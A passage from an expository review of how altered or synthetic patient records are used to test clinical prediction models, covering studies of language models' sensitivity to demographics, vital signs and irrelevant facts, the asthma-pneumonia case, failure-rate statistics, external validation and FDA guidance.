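All three models gave the lowest risk when a note described the patient as transgender. Only seven patients in the training data were described that way, so a held-out test could never have measured this effect. Editing the notes produced 9,829 examples. Van Aken and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate being transgender with being young, because most of those seven patients were young. This could lead the models to underestimate the risk of an older transgender patient. The differences are small, at most 0.016, and an average change of that size would be within Wu and colleagues' invariance tolerance of 0.05. But an average can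 hide larger increases and decreases in the predicted risk of individual patients.

The models differed most in how they responded to age. BioBERT's predicted mortality hardly changed until the over-90 marker appeared. PubMedBERT's rose slightly after 60 and more steeply after 90, while CORe's closely followed the training data, including many of its peaks and troughs. The models also predicted a higher risk of irregular heart rhythms at 73 than at 74. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that the models treat ages as separate words rather than as ordered numbers. A test that adds ten years at a time could easily miss such a difference between adjacent ages.

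The right answer is less clear for gender and ethnicity. BioBERT predicted fewer urinary tract disorders when a note described a man. This is medically reasonable, but an invariance test would count it as a fault if the change were large enough. CORe and BioBERT predicted many diagnoses less often when a note mentioned that the patient was African American. Van Aken and colleagues consider this pattern potentially harmful because it could reinforce existing disadvantages in care.

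### Vital signs in notes read by language models

In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) tested eight general and medical language models on 1,001 notes from intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV. They changed one fact at a time, either a demographic characteristic or one of six vital signs, for a total of 166,731 edits. Each note came in two forms, the full text and a short template that listed only the variables under test. Without further training, the models predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and which of four ranges the length of the intensive-care stay would fall into.

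To define the expected direction, Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues put each vital sign on a scale from −2 (very low) through 0 (normal) to 2 (very high). The change in severity is

Δs = |sev(x′)| − |sev(x)|

Raising a heart rate from 89 to 120 moves it from normal to very high, so Δs is 2 and the predicted risk of death and length of stay should both increase. This measure counts any change in the right direction as correct, however small, and a model whose predictions moved at random would be right about half the time.

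The table gives averages over the eight models. The last column shows how often an edit changed the model's most probable answer.

| Task and form of note | Accuracy | Moved in the right direction | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, full notes | 62% | 67.1% | 4.4% |
| Death, templates | 84% | 87.9% | 21.9% |
| Length of stay, full notes | 29% | 65.2% | 3.4% |
| Length of stay, templates | 26% | 81.0% | 29.0% |

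The four ranges of length of stay contain about equal numbers of patients, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%. The models were barely more accurate than that on templates, but 81% of their predictions moved in the right direction. Evidently, a model can connect abnormal vital signs with longer stays even if it can't predict how long a patient will stay.

Predictions of death showed a similar pattern. About 7% of the patients died, so a model that predicts survival for everyone has an accuracy of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.48 averaged over the two outcomes. GPT-OSS-120B had those scores on templates. It changed its yes-or-no answer after only 1.6% of edits, but its probabilities moved in the right direction 82.4% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained information about the vital signs that was almost entirely missing from the answers.

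Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues also measured how far each edit shifted a model's prediction, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prediction for the unedited note. In several models, the shift grew with the change in severity. On full notes, GPT-4.1-mini's predictions of length of stay shifted steadily further as the edits became more severe, while those of two medical models, Meditron3-Phi4-14B and OpenBioLLM-70B, hardly changed. A large shift can still be in the wrong direction. In the same test, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had the largest average divergences and also the lowest rates of correct direction, 56.2% and 57.6%.

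Monotonicity measures whether the average prediction rises with each increase in severity. Most models scored 100%, including Phi4-14B, even though its predictions moved in the right direction after only 73.1% of edits when predicting death from full notes. Both results are possible because averaging over many patients cancels out errors in individual cases. The monotonicity scores are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that each model's score is based on eight comparisons between averages. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how consistently a model responds to edits in individual patients' records.

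The models also assigned lower probability to the text of the edited notes, as measured by perplexity, and the drop was larger when the edit changed the severity more. The probability fell even when the edit made the patient healthier, possibly because the new value no longer fit the rest of the note. The effect was larger in templates for most models, at least partly because perplexity averages over all the words, and one changed number makes up more of a short text.

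The severity scale makes some of the expected directions doubtful. A systolic blood pressure of 140 gets the same severity as one of 60, although the low value is much more dangerous. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that high and low values can affect length of stay differently, and extremely ill patients may have short stays because they die. The researchers drew new values evenly from each range, so the very low heart rates run from 1 to 40 beats a minute and the very low temperatures go down to 70 °F (21 °C). Some of the edited patients are therefore as unlikely as the strangest ones in Pias and colleagues' tests.

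### Adding facts that should not matter

A tester can also add irrelevant facts and check that the prediction stays the same. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, generated 50 synthetic patients with 15 relevant facts each, such as diagnosis, depression score and sleep. They then added up to 50 supposedly clinically irrelevant facts, five at a time, including eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient likes chocolate. This gave 11 versions of each patient, including the original. Four language models scored the risk of hospitalisation for each version five times under each of four prompts, for a total of 44,000 runs.

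The measure of instability was the absolute difference between two averages, each taken over five runs:

Δ = |r̄(with added facts) − r̄(without them)|

The abstract reports a statistically significant effect "across all models and prompts", but the detailed results don't support that. Of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, only 10 show a significant increase in instability as facts accumulate at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and only 8 do at the stricter threshold Panda and colleagues adopted to allow for multiple tests. GPT-4o mini became less stable under every prompt, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash did so under just one, where the result misses the stricter threshold.

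This measure is also above zero when the added facts have no effect, because a language model can give different scores to the same profile. If the scores vary normally from run to run with standard deviation σ, the expected difference between two averages of five runs is

σ × √(2/5) × √(2/π) ≈ 0.5σ

With a standard deviation of 5 points, Δ would average about 2.5 points even if the tester changed nothing. Panda and colleagues found that the first five added facts caused the largest increase in instability, and they infer that models are most sensitive to the first irrelevant information. But the baseline's difference from itself is zero by definition, so the first comparison with new runs includes all of this random variation. Scoring the unchanged profiles another five times would show how much of the increase is due to random variation. The later increases, as more facts are added, are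 better evidence of sensitivity because random variation of constant size would not produce a trend.

Some of the 50 facts could also matter clinically. A psychiatrist might ask about exercise, relationship status, religion or skipping breakfast, all of which are on the list. A model that lowers the predicted risk for someone who exercises has not necessarily made a mistake. Eye colour and a preferred music service are much less likely to matter, so reporting them separately would give a cleaner test.

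The models' explanations were sometimes clearly wrong. In one, having a driving licence raised the risk score by 0.5 as a "potential barrier to accessing care". In others, liking vegetables and donating blood each lowered it by 0.2. The prompts partly encouraged this, since two of them required the contributions to add up exactly to the total. Panda and colleagues suggest that having to weigh every feature may have made the logical prompt the least stable. They also note that the stated contributions may not reflect what determined the score.

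### Equally accurate models that respond differently

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) tested kidney-injury models on altered patient records and found differences between them that held-out data did not reveal. The experiment used the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained three types of recurrent network, five times each with different random seeds, to predict every six hours during a hospital stay whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. The 15 models performed almost equally well on held-out patients, with a normalised area under the precision-recall curve of between 34.59 and 36.61.

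Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury from creatinine in the blood. Most patients have their creatinine measured in the morning as part of a broad set of tests, but staff may order extra measurements at other times, often with fewer other tests, when a patient needs closer monitoring. A model could therefore learn to treat the timing of a test as a sign of risk, whatever the result, but this would work only as long as the hospital kept the same testing routine.

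To find out how much the networks relied on non-physiological information, the researchers moved each patient's whole record to a different time of day. In a second version, they also deleted the blood tests outside the basic panel. Performance got worse and the gaps between the models widened, especially when the researchers made both changes. Neither change should have made much difference if the networks used only physiological information.

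Two of the networks differed only in their random seeds, yet one was far more sensitive to the edits than the other. The edits moved some of each network's risk estimates across the alert threshold, but mostly for different patients or at different times. A hospital choosing between the two on held-out performance would have had no reason to prefer either.

The edits are imperfect checks of invariance because kidney function varies somewhat over the day and the deleted tests contain real information about the patient, as the researchers acknowledge. Some loss of performance is therefore reasonable, but these factors can't explain why two networks with the same design and training data responded so differently to the same edits. The researchers also trained a model without the time of day, and it did just as well on held-out patients, so at least that part of the shortcut was unnecessary.

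The result of a paired test applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a hospital retrains the model, even on the same data, it needs to repeat the test.

### A heart-disease pilot with doubtful labels

Wu and colleagues tried their relations in a pilot on the Cleveland heart-disease dataset, which has 303 patients and 13 input features. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network on 80% of the patients and tested them on the remaining 61. These are not sequence models, because each patient has only one record. The table shows how often each model violated each relation.

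| | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.871 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| Age + 5 years | 0.0% | 32.8% | 39.3% |
| Resting blood pressure + 15 mmHg | 67.2% | 31.1% | 49.2% |
| Cholesterol + 30 mg/dl | 80.3% | 45.9% | 29.5% |
| ST depression + 1 | 86.9% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Sex swapped | 86.9% | 63.9% | 27.9% |

The first four changes should not lower the predicted risk, and the last should not change it. The failures in the ST depression row look alarming because ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace, can indicate a poor blood supply to the heart muscle. Wu and colleagues explain that the logistic regression had learned negative coefficients for ST depression and cholesterol. They conclude that models can rank patients well while contradicting medical knowledge.

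A simpler explanation may be that Wu and colleagues used a copy of the dataset with reversed labels. They state that 54.5% of the patients have heart disease. According to the dataset's documentation file, *heart disease.names*, the Cleveland data contain 164 patients in class 0 and 139 in classes 1 to 4. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) page defines 0 as no disease and 1 to 4 as disease, so 45.9% of the patients have heart disease and 54.1% do not. In one of the reversed copies in circulation, 165 of the 303 patients, or 54.5%, are labeled as having the disease.

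If Wu and colleagues used such a copy, their models predicted the probability of being healthy. More ST depression should lower that probability, so the "violations" would be correct behaviour. AUROC would not reveal the reversal, because reversing both the labels and the order of the scores leaves it unchanged.

Correcting the labels by swapping them and refitting the logistic regression would reverse the sign of every coefficient and turn each prediction f(x) into 1 − f(x). Since the model responds to a given change in the same direction for every patient, the violation rates for blood pressure, cholesterol and ST depression would all fall to zero. The rate for age would probably rise above zero, since its coefficient would become negative. The result for sex would stay at 86.9%, because the direction of a change doesn't matter in an invariance test.

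The other two models would not become exact mirror images, but if they came close, the patients who now violate the ST-depression relation would satisfy it, and the violation rate would be at most about 23%.

The age result fits reversed labels less well, because the positive coefficient would then mean that older patients had less heart disease. That is possible if the other features already account for most of the effect of age. Even with correct labels, the way patients were selected could produce odd coefficients. The diagnoses come from angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, which doctors generally order for people they already suspect of having heart disease. Someone with normal cholesterol may have been referred because of another strong warning sign. Rerunning the pilot on the original file would show whether the labels were the problem.

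Wu and colleagues plan to check each relation's direction in real patient data and have clinicians review it before using it, but they postponed both steps until the larger study on intensive-care patients. The data check would probably have caught reversed labels, because comparing ST depression in patients labelled as diseased and healthy would have revealed the contradiction. Clinicians might also have objected to the sex relation. Sex is a risk factor for heart disease and one of the model's inputs, so a change of more than 0.05 in the prediction is not necessarily an error.

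The pilot's second experiment has a different flaw. To imitate a programming error, Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of every patient's blood pressure, so that 130 became −130, and retrained the models. AUROC changed by at most 0.007, while the violation rate for blood pressure changed by 31 to 67 percentage points. They present this as a fault that AUROC missed and their method detected.

But they reversed the sign in both the training and the test data. If w is the logistic regression's coefficient for blood pressure b, the retrained model can simply learn −w:

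(−w) × (−b) = w × b

The models adapted to the reversed values. A decision tree, for example, can do this by replacing "below 130" with "above −130". Every prediction stays the same, so the AUROC stays at 0.871 and doesn't reveal the reversal.

The large change in the violation rate came from a filter that excludes implausible values. After the test added 15, a value of −130 became −115, far below the filter's lower limit of 80. The filter excluded all 61 patients, so Wu and colleagues recorded the violation rate as 0%. They note that this doesn't mean the models passed, and they describe the loss of all test cases as a detectable signal in itself. A range check on the input produces that signal without a model or a metamorphic relation.

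Without the filter, the test would have been misleading. Adding 15 to a negated blood pressure is the same as lowering the real one by 15. The original logistic regression predicted a lower risk at higher blood pressure, so its retrained version would predict a higher risk after the edit and pass the test for every patient. The supposedly faulty model would have had a violation rate of 0%, compared with 67.2% for the original. A more realistic experiment would keep the trained model unchanged and reverse the sign only in the new data it receives, as could happen after a software update. The coefficient would then be wrong for those data, and the error could show up in the AUROC.

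## What passing or failing a probe says about real patients

A single failed case can prove that a model has a fault. If a model gives a patient with an oxygen saturation of 34% a low risk of death, it does not reliably recognise critically ill patients, whatever its average accuracy. A pass proves much less, because it covers only the cases the tester tried. A model that correctly gives this patient a high risk might still give a low risk to an older patient with the same reading.

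A failed probe is valid evidence only if the model could receive such an input in use, the expected answer is right, and the tester enters the record as the hospital would. In the heart-disease pilot, the labels may have been reversed, which would make the expected answers wrong.

Even when a failure is valid, how much the fault matters depends on how many real patients resemble the failing case, how often the model fails on them, and what staff do with the prediction.

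### Failure rates on chosen cases

Suppose that patients of type k make up a share wₖ of a hospital's patients, and that the model fails on a share rₖ of them. The overall failure rate is

R = Σₖ wₖ rₖ

A probe can estimate rₖ if its cases resemble real patients of that type. But the tester decides how many cases of each type to include, so their shares in the test don't match those in a hospital. If a model fails on 60% of patients with severe hypothermia and 2% of everyone else, its failure rate is 31% on a test set in which half the patients have hypothermia. In a hospital where one patient in 1,000 has it, the rate is 2.06%. Pias and colleagues' models missed 66% of injuries, which is also a rate for the mix of cases in their test.

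A tester who knows how common each type is among real patients can reweight the results to match, but reweighting can't account for types missing from the test. It also helps little when an algorithm has searched for cases the model fails on, because those cases aren't representative of their type.

Random sampling gives each type its real share, on average. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n randomly chosen patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

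(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model has no failures in n patients, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. This is about 1% after no failures in 300 patients and about 0.1% after none in 3,000. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a hospital with 100,000 patients a year could still see 100 failures annually.

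The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, use a standard correction for cases that come in groups. If each group has m cases and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A vision model gave 243 answers about 27 video clips, nine per clip. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 between answers about the same clip, they carry about as much information as 93 independent answers. For the same reason, making more variations of the same few patients adds little. With five seed patients, as in nearly all of Pias and colleagues' hospital cases, and the same correlation, the effective number of independent answers can't exceed 5/0.2 = 25, however many variations the tester makes.

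Random sampling can also miss failures on rare diseases. If one patient in 10,000 has a certain disease, a random sample of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including none of them. The sample could then show no failures, which would put the limit on the failure rate at 0.1%, even if the model fails on every patient with the disease. A synthetic patient with that disease could reveal the fault, but not how often it occurs.

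### Inputs unlike the training data

Changing one fact in a record can produce a combination that the training data do not contain. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) explains why this can mislead. It examines methods that alter one feature independently of the others to find out how a model uses it. One method shuffles a feature's values among the records and measures how much worse the predictions become. Another varies one feature across its range in a single record and tracks the prediction, much as Pias and colleagues did with vital signs.

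When features are related, both methods test the model where it has little or no data. For example, shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes sex would create pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

Hooker and Mentch used simulated data so they knew the right answer. In their simplest example, the outcome is x₁ plus a little noise. The other feature, x₂, does not affect the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They trained random forests on 200 such records, nearly all of which lay along a diagonal, with both features low or both high.

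Within that band, the forests did well. But there were hardly any examples similar to a record with a high x₁ and a low x₂. For such a record, some of the trees in a forest used an average from the corner where both features are high, and others used one from the corner where both are low. The forests' predictions therefore depended on x₂, which has no effect. Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 neural networks, and the networks' predictions differed from one another much more away from the data than within it.

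In a larger simulation with ten features and 2,000 records, five features had the same true effect, and two of those five were strongly correlated. For random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger coefficient. This did not happen with linear regression, because a given change in a feature shifts its prediction by the same amount whatever the record's original values.

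*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats this test case. Correlation again inflated the two features' importance in the random forest, but in the neural network their importance stayed close to its value for uncorrelated features. A model's behavior on inputs unlike its training data evidently depends on the model and how it was trained, so a tester can't predict it from the type of model alone.

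When a synthetic patient is unlike those in the training data, a strange prediction may be an accident of extrapolation that another training run might not repeat. One remedy is to change a feature only to values that are realistic given the rest of the record. This requires a model of how features vary together, which is hard to build for thousands of medical codes.

Tests that stay close to the data can also miss parts of a model's behavior. Hooker and Mentch point out that a model can contain a sharp threshold some distance from any observed record. Small changes to real records would then have almost no effect and would not reveal the threshold.

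### When an unusual input is a fair test

One defence of off-distribution probes is that hospitals also send models unusual inputs. Staff make typing errors, laboratories change units, and some patients have rare combinations of symptoms. Hooker and Mentch mainly criticise methods that summarise which features matter. A tester may instead want to know what the model will do with one particular record, which is relevant if that record can occur. A record can describe a pregnant man because someone entered the wrong sex or because the patient is a transgender man. Such a record is therefore a reasonable safety test, but it is too rare to count as heavily as the records of pregnant women in a measure of how much pregnancy affects the model's predictions.

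An input can also be off-distribution without being medically unusual. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) studied the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia. In 91% of the records, the heart rate was 0, which meant staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. A healthy rate of 75 is therefore off-distribution for a model trained on these records. If another hospital entered every measured heart rate, the model would have to extrapolate for most patients there.

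Testing a model with an unusual synthetic patient is justified when the tester can say how the input would reach the model and what should happen when it does. A diastolic blood pressure of 1 mmHg could come from a faulty sensor, in which case the software should reject the value rather than predict death. If the case represents a rare presentation, a clinician should confirm that a living patient could have that combination of values. The 200 identical visits in the Doctor AI experiment don't meet this standard, because no ordinary patient or data error would produce them. Even when the cases are justified, the share that the model fails should not be treated as a failure rate among real patients.

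### The pneumonia model that considered asthma protective

Caruana and colleagues describe a case in which the data were realistic and the prediction was accurate, but acting on the prediction would have been dangerous. In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

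The project also tried a program that learns readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) later recalled asking the project's doctors about this rule, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma tend to notice breathing problems early and seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than other patients with pneumonia.

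A hospital that used these predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that made their risk low.

Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one coefficient. They assumed that the neural networks had learned it too. They could have tried to repair the networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma patients, but they worried more about what else the networks might have learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear at low risk. The researchers decided to go forward only with models they could understand, such as logistic regression, even if these were less accurate.

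Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that adds up separate risk scores for each feature and for some pairs of features. Its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and a user can inspect every score. The model again gave a lower risk to patients with asthma. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains the newly found patterns too, but say this needs further investigation.

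An altered-record probe could have revealed the asthma pattern in the neural networks without anyone understanding their weights. A tester could have added asthma to some records and seen the predicted risk fall. But if the researchers had then fixed the asthma problem, the networks would have passed the same probe even if they still predicted too low a risk for patients with lung disease or chest pain.

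### Association and effect

A held-out test would not have revealed the danger, because the held-out patients with asthma had received the same intensive treatment. As an invented example, suppose that patients with both asthma and pneumonia have a 5% risk of death in intensive care and a 30% risk at home. If 95% of them go to intensive care, their observed risk is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%

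Of these patients, 6.25% died, well below the 10.86% of all patients in the dataset who died. A model that predicts this rate for them is perfectly calibrated. If the hospital responds by sending them all home, 30% of them will die.

The model estimates P(death | asthma), the risk among patients with asthma under the care they usually received. The admission decision depends on P(death | asthma, do(send home)), where "do" means the hospital sends the patient home regardless of what it would normally have done. These risks can differ widely when doctors based past treatment on the same facts the model uses.

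A paired test changes only the record, not anyone's asthma or treatment, so it can't measure the effect of either. If adding asthma to the record lowers the predicted risk, the model has learned an association, which may be real but doesn't show what asthma does to a patient. Similarly, if predicted risk rises with blood pressure, that doesn't prove that lowering blood pressure would help.

Whether a fall in predicted risk is a fault depends on how people will use the model. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that forecasts deaths to set its prices. Its forecasts would be better if the model included the lower mortality of patients with asthma. The rule "adding asthma must not lower the risk" suits a model that guides admissions but would make the insurer's forecasts worse. A metamorphic relation like this one should therefore state the model's intended use as well as the expected direction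 of the change in risk.

Caruana also warns that deleting asthma, chest pain and heart disease from the data does not solve the problem. Other features can carry much of the same information. Wheezing, for example, was among the 46 features in the pneumonia data.

### How many changes are needed

The pneumonia case raises the question of how many facts a tester must change before concluding that a model uses its inputs properly. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a tester needs at least n independent changes to establish that a model uses all n of its inputs.

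Their tests concern models that estimate the speed of a falling droplet from a video with a ruler in the picture. With the frame rate fixed, there are two inputs, the distance the droplet moves in pixels (v₁) and the number of millimetres per pixel according to the ruler (v₂). They assume that the model's estimate has the form

π(v) = κ v₁^θ₁ v₂^θ₂

where κ is a constant. An exponent of 0 means that the model ignores that input, and a correct model has θ₁ = θ₂ = 1. If the tester multiplies the inputs by a₁ and a₂, the estimate changes by a factor r, with

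log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂

Each test therefore gives one equation, and there are two unknown exponents. One test could relabel the ruler so that every distance on it doubles. Another could enlarge the picture to twice its size, which doubles the distance in pixels and halves the millimetres per pixel. The table shows how the estimate should change.

| Model | Ruler values doubled | Picture enlarged |
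|---|---|---|
| Uses both inputs correctly | × 2 | × 1 |
| Tracks the droplet but ignores the ruler | × 1 | × 2 |
| Always gives the same answer | × 1 | × 1 |

Relabelling and enlarging together distinguish a correct model, a model that ignores the ruler, and a model that ignores the whole video and so always gives the same answer. Relabelling alone can't separate the two faulty models, and enlarging alone can't separate the correct model from the one that ignores the video. Multiplying the ruler's values by ten instead of two would not help, because it gives the same equation on a larger scale.

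The paper's title somewhat overstates the point. Under these assumptions, changing the ruler alone is enough to show whether the model uses it. Learning about the other inputs requires more tests.

The assumed form rarely fits a clinical model because it requires that doubling an input always multiply the output by the same factor. That can't be true of a risk that rises at both low and high blood pressure. Many clinical inputs are also codes that are either present or absent, so they can't be doubled. A similar result holds for logistic regression, where each edit changes the log-odds by a weighted sum of the changes in the inputs, so n independent edits are enough to determine all n weights.

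Inputs to a neural network can interact, so testing each of n codes separately may not be enough. Suppose a network raises the predicted risk only if a patient takes two particular drugs together. Adding just one of them to a record that contains neither leaves the prediction unchanged, so the network appears to ignore both drugs unless the tester adds them together. If each of n codes can be present or absent, they have 2ⁿ possible combinations, which is too many to test for a vocabulary of thousands.

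Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the only model on which Khanbayov and colleagues ran all their tests. Halving the ruler's values multiplied the model's average estimate by 0.794, which implies an exponent of 0.33 for the ruler. Doubling them multiplied the estimate by 0.808, which implies an exponent of −0.31. No single exponent fits both results, so the theorem does not apply to this model.

Another result from Khanbayov and colleagues does not depend on the assumed form. They asked three models to read the ruler under three equally frequent conditions, each with a different correct answer. A model that ignores the ruler can be right in at most one condition, so its expected score is at most one third. All three models scored almost zero. When told to report fixed values whatever the video showed, each scored exactly one third, because the fixed answer was correct in one condition. Clinical testers could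 calculate a similar baseline before running a probe, such as the score of a model that always raises an alert.

### What real patients have to add

Evidence from real patients has to show how the model performs at the actual frequencies of diseases and errors. Pang and colleagues kept the real outcome rates in all 14 tasks of their benchmark, rather than selecting equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. The outcome rate can greatly affect the share of a model's alerts that are correct. If a model flags 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it, 89% of its alerts are correct in a test set where half the patients have the disease, but only 7% are correct in a population where 1% have it.

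External validation means testing the model at another hospital or health system, with different patients and recording habits. Pang and colleagues took a Mamba model trained on Stanford data and tested it on records from Columbia University's medical centre in New York. They could not directly evaluate another Stanford model, MOTOR, because the two datasets represented the units of numerical values differently. A probe written in the original hospital's format would not have exposed this problem.

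Evaluators have to check calibration separately for rare conditions, with confidence intervals. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10% for 40 patients with a rare disease, and eight of them (20%) have the outcome. The exact 95% interval runs from 9% to 36%, so the model could be well calibrated or underestimating the risk by more than a factor of three. With 80 outcomes among 400 patients, the interval would be about 16% to 24%, which would rule out good calibration.

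Estimating a 10% risk to within two percentage points requires about 860 patients with the disease. If one person in 10,000 has it, finding that many patients would take a population of 8.6 million, more than the 5.3 million patients in Pang and colleagues' data. For many rare diseases, hospitals would have to pool their records to find enough patients.

A prospective study can begin by running the model silently, without showing staff its output. This tests the model on live data, including delays and missing results that researchers may have cleaned up in older records. But the pneumonia model would probably have passed a silent test, because doctors would have continued to give patients with asthma intensive treatment. External validation at a hospital with the same practice would not have exposed the problem either. To find out whether a model improves care, researchers have to compare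 patients' outcomes when staff use its predictions and when they don't. Before that comparison puts patients at risk, researchers can use synthetic patients to look for predictions that doctors consider dangerous to act on.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report about clinical prediction models. Constructed cases do not appear in any of the items. The checklist does not prescribe how to evaluate a model, so a study can comply fully without running any probes.

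Several items on the checklist would still be useful in a report on a probe. Researchers should justify the sample size, give confidence intervals, and report performance in key subgroups. They should also describe the qualifications of anyone who judges outcomes subjectively and any steps taken to blind those judges, which would have made the Foresight test easier to interpret. Another item covers what treatments patients received and how the researchers handled those treatments, information missing from the asthma prediction. Developers should explain how users ought to deal with poor-quality or unavailable inputs, and a probe with missing or impossible values could test whether those instructions work.

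FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, published nonbinding draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 and lists the final version on its agenda as a planned topic. In the draft, FDA defines validation as objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use, and warns that performance can suffer when the input data differ from those used in development. FDA also cites a rule that manufacturers must test devices under "actual or simulated use conditions". This wording could include constructed cases, but it doesn't mean that passing them is enough to establish accuracy in patients. An international standard was due to replace most of the regulation containing that rule in February 2026, and FDA considers the standard's requirements substantially similar.

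In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper proposes that developers first benchmark a device's clinical knowledge and safety behaviour outside clinical use, then confirm its performance under real or clinically representative conditions. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* adds that the amount of evidence would depend on the device's intended use and risk.

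Constructed cases could contribute to the second stage, clinical confirmation, as well as the first. The options for confirmation include interactions with standardised patients (people trained to play a patient), tests on past records, silent use in a hospital, and prospective studies. The paper imposes no new requirements, as National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out. The paper also mainly covers devices that accept open-ended inputs and produce variable outputs, so it may not apply to a model that converts a coded record into a single risk score.
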